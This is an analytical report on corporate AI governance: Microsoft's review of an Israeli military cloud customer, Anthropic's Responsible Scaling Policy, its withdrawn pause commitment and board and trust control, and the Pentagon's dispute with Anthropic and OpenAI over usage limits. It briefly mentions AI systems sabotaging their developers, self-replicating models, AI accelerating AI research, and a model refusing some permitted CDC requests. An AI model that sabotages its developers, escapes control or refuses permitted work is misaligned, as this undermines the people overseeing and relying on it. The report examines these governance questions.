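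The first review was a broad check for whether anyone had used the technology to harm people or had broken the terms. By the second, investigators knew which unit and what kind of data to look for, and a large storage bill is much more informative once someone has alleged what the storage is for. Still, Microsoft could have asked more questions before the Guardian investigated. An intelligence agency wanted a customised area of the cloud for enormous quantities of audio, and Microsoft could have required a written explanation of whose voices were recorded without opening any files. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* points out that the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft says it follows, call for extra checks in conflict zones.

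The protesters were right that Microsoft's checks had missed something serious. The findings don't prove their larger accusation, that the company was complicit in war crimes, but they don't rule it out either, since Microsoft's investigators never examined how the military used the recordings. Microsoft would probably have left the services running without the outside reporting, since its own review had found nothing wrong three months earlier. The staff protests seem to have had a smaller effect. Microsoft said it had begun the first review in response to concerns from employees and the public, and the protests made it harder for the company to treat the Guardian's story as a minor complaint about one customer.

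### A new reporting channel, and departures in Israel

On 5 November 2025 Smith announced "Trusted Technology Review", a way for employees to report suspected violations of Microsoft's policies on how it develops and supplies technology. He added it to the portal where staff already reported misconduct, according to GeekWire, which published his message. Employees can report anonymously, and Microsoft's policy against retaliation applies. Halverson's *Pressured on Israel work, Microsoft asks employees to flag violations* describes the channel as a response to the reports about surveillance data.

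An engineer can now use the channel to formally object to another team's contract, which fills a gap that also existed in Google's review process. A dedicated group follows up on each report and passes it to other teams where appropriate. On paper, though, employees have only a right to give input, because neither Smith's message nor Microsoft's later summary sets a deadline for an answer, specifies who makes the final decision, or commits Microsoft to telling the employee what happened.

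Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that he was stepping down, while EFF refers to reports that Microsoft had fired him. Several managers responsible for governance at the subsidiary also left, and Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge. According to The Decoder, which cites Globes, the company had investigated whether its Israeli staff were open enough with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. If they weren't, the failure was partly in Microsoft's own escalation path and not only in its limited view of its customer's data.

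Microsoft completed its inquiry on 4 June 2026 with the same factual findings as in September. It promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts, regular checks on whether a project had changed, and clearer guidance for employees on when to escalate a concern. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that it would also change how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. This last change may matter more than the anonymous portal, because an employee who learns through a clearance what a customer is doing may be legally forbidden to tell headquarters, even anonymously.

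Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures in Israel. The company still does business with the ministry. Globes reported in May that the ministry wanted to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale.

Employees have since filed internal ethics reports about another customer, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Microsoft says it does not believe the agency is using its cloud for mass surveillance, according to a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a peace and justice group. The proposal asks the board to report on whether Microsoft's checks can detect misuse by customers, since the Guardian, rather than Microsoft, found the misuse in Israel.

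## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: who decides, and the withdrawn promise to pause

Microsoft told its employees how to report a problem, but not who would make the final decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives the final decision on severe risks to two officers and lists the cases in which they need other people's approval. The policy also used to include a fixed commitment to stop training a model, or hold it back, if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, before it had ever had to pause while its competitors carried on.

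### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI systems that sabotage their developers' work. It does not cover Anthropic's two limits on military use, for example.

Decisions are built around a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. The report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and it has to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It goes through four steps:

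1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees comment on gaps and weak arguments. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, read the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what Anthropic will train or release.
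4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the body with the right to elect a majority of the board.

Employees who comment have only the right to give input. But their comments go to the board with the report, so directors can read an objection that the chief executive overruled. OpenAI described nothing similar for the testers who thought its GPT-4o update seemed slightly off.

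Since both officers must approve a report, the RSO appears to have a veto, but Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree. The RSO is also an employee, and the policy has no rule about who may appoint or dismiss the RSO, so the veto could be weak against a determined chief executive.

The board and the trust normally hear about a decision after the two officers have made it. The board could presumably still reverse it, but by then customers may already have the model. Anthropic doesn't write a full Risk Report for each launch. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, and the RSO has to approve the release.

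### When the board and the trust must approve

The two officers can't decide alone if they rely heavily on what competitors are doing. For example, if a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but a rival already sells a model that helps just as much, Anthropic could argue that its release would add little to the danger. Anthropic calls this *marginal risk analysis*. If it plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

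This is the only point where the trust itself can veto a decision under the RSP. A veto is sensible here because any company that wants to launch will find the argument convenient, and the argument gets stronger as other companies get more careless. OpenAI's framework has a comparable exception, but OpenAI's leadership judges whether the conditions apply.

Somebody still has to decide whether the argument about competitors plays a major role. Executives who want to avoid asking for approval could base their case on safeguards and mention competitors only in passing. The board and trust would also see that report, but only after the decision. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, calls the approval rules substantive safeguards but asks who makes sure Anthropic gets the approvals before proceeding.

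In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an external review of any Risk Report. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see almost everything and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic gives them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, so their comments may come too late to affect a release. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report.

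### How staff report a breach

An employee who suspects that Anthropic has broken the RSP can ask about it informally or file a report. According to its public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added the informal route in a revised reporting policy that it issued to staff in February 2026 and published in March. The informal route is useful because an engineer may not know whether skipping a test broke a rule, and may not want to accuse a colleague to find out.

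Formal reports can be anonymous. The RSO must receive and handle them, but Anthropic must also let staff take them to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation, though it sets no deadline.

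The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including the ones Anthropic found to be wrong. That makes it harder for a manager to bury a complaint. If a report is right and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board, and it may also tell the public.

The RSO approves releases, interprets the policy where its wording is unclear, and handles complaints that someone has broken it, and these jobs conflict. A complaint that a release violated the RSP will often be about a decision the RSO approved. The rule about a board member helps only if the complaint is treated as being about the RSO's conduct. The RSP has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the same decisions, and the alternative executive quite possibly works for the chief executive.

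About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the decisions were good. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

Until July 2026, Anthropic was supposed to give unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now it has to give them to at least 200 people, about 4% of the 5,300 employees reported in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, which is reasonable, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice and report an omission.

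In a 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that one set of tests was three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses in compliance posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

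In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger lapse in a Risk Report. Its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure counts in favour of the procedure, since Risk Reports have to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards that Anthropic described earlier, but 11 months is a long time for the filters to be off at a company with this many ways to report a problem.

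### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In the first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous and matched them with groups of safeguards called *AI Safety Levels*. If a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop training it or withhold it from release. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing ..." unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable.

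The promise to pause always had an exception, which Anthropic broadened in October 2024. The 2023 exception applied only in an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would consult governments before using it. The 2024 exception, in a footnote, said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to regulate.

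Other requirements became looser over the same period:

- In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests that it had specified in advance, with board approval, to decide whether a model was dangerous. Staff would instead argue that the model was far enough from the threshold.
- In the same revision, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help stopped being an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It became a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing.
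- In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.
- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing a model, from the threats that its third safety level had to withstand. It released its first model under that standard about a week later.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. It argued, for instance, that the main danger at the third level came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Still, the timing of the last change is awkward, because it narrowed a requirement just before the company had to meet it.

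On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anthropic still publishes its view of what would keep catastrophic risk low, but as recommendations for the whole industry that it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Its plans for its own safeguards are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them.

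Anthropic handled the withdrawal far more openly than Google handled the removal of its weapons pledge. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version in a post that discussed the reasons for it, and it keeps the old versions online. An executive also can't change the policy alone. The chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the LTBT.

Even so, the policy is easy to change. The trust can only give input on amendments, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the 2026 amendments were small, and version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, gave the trust more power.

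### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because of a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic paused while companies with weaker safeguards kept going, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

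The argument is plausible but doesn't fully explain the change. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and made the promise anyway. And the 2024 exception already covered the clearest version of the problem, a rival that goes ahead without proper safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky's point about the pressure not to find dangerous capabilities is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic's public record from that winter fits it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A company in that position has to base a very expensive decision on its own staff's subjective judgement.

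Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer has to stop when the threshold is crossed, so admitting that it has been crossed has less serious consequences. If Karnofsky is right, the company should now be more willing to admit it.

### A threshold met in November 2026

The current version of the threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective in a year, twice the rate would make it 81 times more effective in a year, as much progress as in two normal years.

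Early in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the 9 and 10 November statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

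This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, since Anthropic announced the crossing before any single model had clearly made it. But the models had improved a great deal since February, and the threshold was defined differently. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a company that hides a material fact from investors can face lawsuits, so legal risk may have influenced the announcement as much as the new RSP did.

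### What the critics say

Williams and Freund of GovAI saw both a gain in honesty and a loss of restraint in the withdrawal. Other critics have been harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement about the risks the company was taking. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the center's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The newsletter also points out that Anthropic went public despite warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The number of signatures is evidence of how widely people distrust the company, but it doesn't show how dangerous the company's models are.

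The charge of inconsistency has some support in Anthropic's own documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing for its share listing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concluded that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Anthropic argues in its defence that a safety-minded company at the front of the field can influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in late November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy responsible practices because job candidates, and sometimes customers, prefer companies that have them. He concedes that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He considers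 a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he does want to slow it down, and he proposes laws that would let the industry do so together.

If that influence is real, the 2023 promise to pause should have been among the practices other companies copied. Job candidates could easily compare a published commitment with another employer's policy. Anthropic now says, roughly, that it would strongly consider pausing, which gives competitors much less to match.

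### What Anthropic still promises

The current RSP still contains some promises, all conditional on what competitors are doing. In these promises, *highly capable* describes a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
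| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained catastrophic risk | To match those competitors' overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic has promised only to strongly consider pausing.

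The old and new policies differ most when it is unclear what competitors are doing. Before 2026, Anthropic had to stop unless it could point to a rival going ahead without safeguards. Now it may go ahead unless it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, or strong evidence that all its rivals are safe. Companies rarely know that much about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic expects that it often won't be able to tell whether either situation applies.

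The promise to delay when in the lead became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. That came close to satisfying half of the condition, since Anthropic now expects to build models of the kind the promise describes. The other half, clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, would be hard to show. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, so any lead it has is small. In a race this close, a pause would set Anthropic back against its competitors, but the promise doesn't require one.

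Anthropic has made firmer promises about particular safeguards. It has committed to keep its protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever other companies do. The 11 months without filters for contractors show that such a promise can fail through neglect.

### A delay without a promise

Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it wants, and on 30 November it announced that it had done so. Amodei wrote that the company was delaying the release of its latest model because its *misuse classifiers*, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was also limiting its own employees' use of a model while it strengthened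 monitoring. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

In the same announcement, he said outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. The company will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones.

The six-week delay counts against the view that Anthropic stopped caring about safeguards once it dropped the promise. Six weeks matters when a competitor can release a new model at any time, and the announcement came only 11 days after the company's shares began trading. But no rule seems to have required the delay, and it had some political value to Amodei, who was also using it to argue for legislation that would slow everyone down. It is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders are willing to do now,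 but weaker evidence of what would happen if they changed their minds.

The other people who might then insist on a delay are the directors and the trust.

### Who controls Anthropic after the share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering, according to NPR, and gained many investors with an interest in its quarterly results.

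The LTBT is supposed to balance their influence. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) emphasised that trustees hold no equity in the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety.

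According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the seven co-founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Outside investors therefore cannot elect directors against the founders' wishes or remove those the trust elects.

The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. Sharma notes that one of its seats requires additional approval. Another was empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie. So shortly before the listing, the trust's three directors could not have outvoted Amodei on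 a disputed launch, even if they had all agreed.

The founders can also remove the trust altogether if all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a powerful model, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way. Requiring all seven founders to agree does protect the trust, because any one of them could refuse.

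Anthropic's employees are in a similar position to OpenAI's in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board and a planned share sale was at risk. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, more than twice what all of OpenAI was worth in that sale. Each co-founder has more than $20 billion. Many of these people joined because they were worried about AI, and some may well side with the trust. But a long delay would probably cost them a lot of money, and unlike OpenAI's employees, they may have a formal way to overrule the people who ordered it.

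### Who could enforce the rules

The trust agreement limits who can sue to enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma, the trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share can do so. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Hiscott and Hendrycks give for the listing, a stake that size would probably cost on the order of $100 billion. An investor who first bought shares at the listing could not sue on this basis before November 2027.

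Apart from the trustees, the parties best placed to enforce the trust are the ones it is meant to restrain. Shareholders keep other legal remedies, and there is a case for the limit, because a low threshold would let any investor who disliked a delay tie up the trust in court. But Sharma's list of parties includes no public authority, whereas California can hold OpenAI to its agreement on the Safety and Security Committee.

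Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to put safety first but does little to force them to. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse such an offer. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

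On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" in the safety of its systems, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this promise is broader than anything in the current RSP and close to the one the company withdrew in February. But he made it in a speech, so departing from it doesn't require the board's approval.

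Sharma suggests that boards budget for a pause before they need one. He also asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement among its managers, its board and the trust. The RSP does not explain this, and the six-week delay in November did not show it, because the chief executive supported the delay. The procedure would be tested if he wanted to release a model and the RSO or the trust's directors did not.

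## The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes": Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 24 February 2026, the same day the company dropped its promise to pause. Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday afternoon to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to supply Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a *supply chain risk*, a legal label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI faced the same demand and signed an agreement on the day the deadline expired.

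### Where Anthropic wrote its two limits

Anthropic put both limits in a usage policy for the Pentagon, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the contractors that supplied Claude to the military agreed to follow them. Much of what is public about these terms comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026 the military policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

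Lin called the policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News later asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

A contract still protected these limits better than a web page would have, because changing a contract takes both parties' agreement. Google's executives could delete their weapons pledge without asking anyone, while the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to drop the limits and began asking months before the deadline.

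The policy seems to have lacked a procedure for settling disagreements about whether a particular use crossed one of the lines, since Lin's account of it includes none. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed handling exceptions by requiring the military to phone the company in real time for permission. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

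Michael and Lin may both have been right. A company that offers to grant exceptions is being flexible, but it also takes on the decision right for each one, and an officer in the middle of an operation has good reason not to want to wait for a software supplier's decision.

Another incident suggests that the two organisations had no agreed way to raise questions. An Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software supplier on the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael cited the comment as evidence that the company was questioning uses its own terms allowed. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. If the contract had named one person on each side to receive such questions, the comment might have been treated only as a question.

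### From the January memorandum to the deadline

The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of these restrictions but kept the two limits.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In one heading, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Hegseth now had a fixed commitment that was incompatible with Anthropic's, and Anthropic was asking for an exception to a rule that applied to the whole department.

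Amodei and Michael privately exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March. Lin called their emails consistently respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile, both organisations hardened their public positions. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". By mid-February the Pentagon was threatening to end its relationship with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). An official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

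At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. If Anthropic did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other government agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

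Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very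 close here."

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the designation threatened far more revenue than that. Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures stood, it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, including at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

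These are Anthropic's own estimates, and Anthropic had a reason to make the harm sound large. The formal designation was also much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei wrote on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the designation applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. But the customers who contacted Anthropic had also read the president's post, and at least one partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

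### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Measures challenged | A designation under a defence procurement law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | A designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains |
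| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that it had punished the company without giving it a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had broken the procurement law he relied on. The government's whole security case was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By the time Lin ruled, nobody disputed that the company could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Lin also thought Michael's friendly email of 4 March was hard to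 reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to a different fear, about how Anthropic might train Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This is technically possible, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude. But Lin found no evidence that the company had ever tried or planned to interfere with military operations, and the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it.

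Even without suspecting sabotage, a military customer might reasonably want to know in advance what a model will refuse to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the evidence suggested bad intent. Testing and a clear contract seem better suited to unexpected refusals than a label meant for saboteurs.

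The courts also described the government's motive differently. In the April order refusing to suspend the designation, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted, the appeals judges wrote that the "impetus" was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses in its contract. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic mainly for making its refusal public. On Lin's account, another company with its own limits that refused quietly would probably lose only the contract, but if the appeals judges are right, the refusal itself could be enough to trigger a designation.

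By December 2026 neither case was clearly over. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

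In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed collaborating with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

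### OpenAI signs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became involved on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI already had a Pentagon contract for prototypes but had not agreed to put its models on classified networks, because it did not think its safeguards were ready. OpenAI signed a classified agreement on 27 February and defended it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

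OpenAI said it had three red lines. Two resembled Anthropic's and ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Its contract allows use "for all lawful purposes" and defines its limits mostly by referring to existing law.

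The contract's weapons clause bars OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle narrow the prohibition by changing that policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, and that later changes would not loosen the limits. But in the wording OpenAI published, the contract specifies a version for only one document, a 2023 Pentagon directive that it cites for its rules on testing. OpenAI's assurance may depend on parts of the contract that it has not published.

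The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. Two days before OpenAI announced the deal, Amodei had explained that existing law might not be enough, because the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life. Critics concluded that OpenAI had agreed to any use the government considered legal, and The Intercept repeated the charge months later in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

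OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement on 2 March. The new text forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This was a substantial improvement because it directly addressed the purchased data Amodei had described. The ban still leaves some room for interpretation. It covers only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, and a system searching foreign communications could collect a lot about Americans without anyone intending it. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

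### OpenAI's case for its own safeguards

OpenAI argued that its agreement protected people better than Anthropic's because it relied on more than contract wording. Its models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could operate its own filters and check that nobody crossed the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the military. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

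| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
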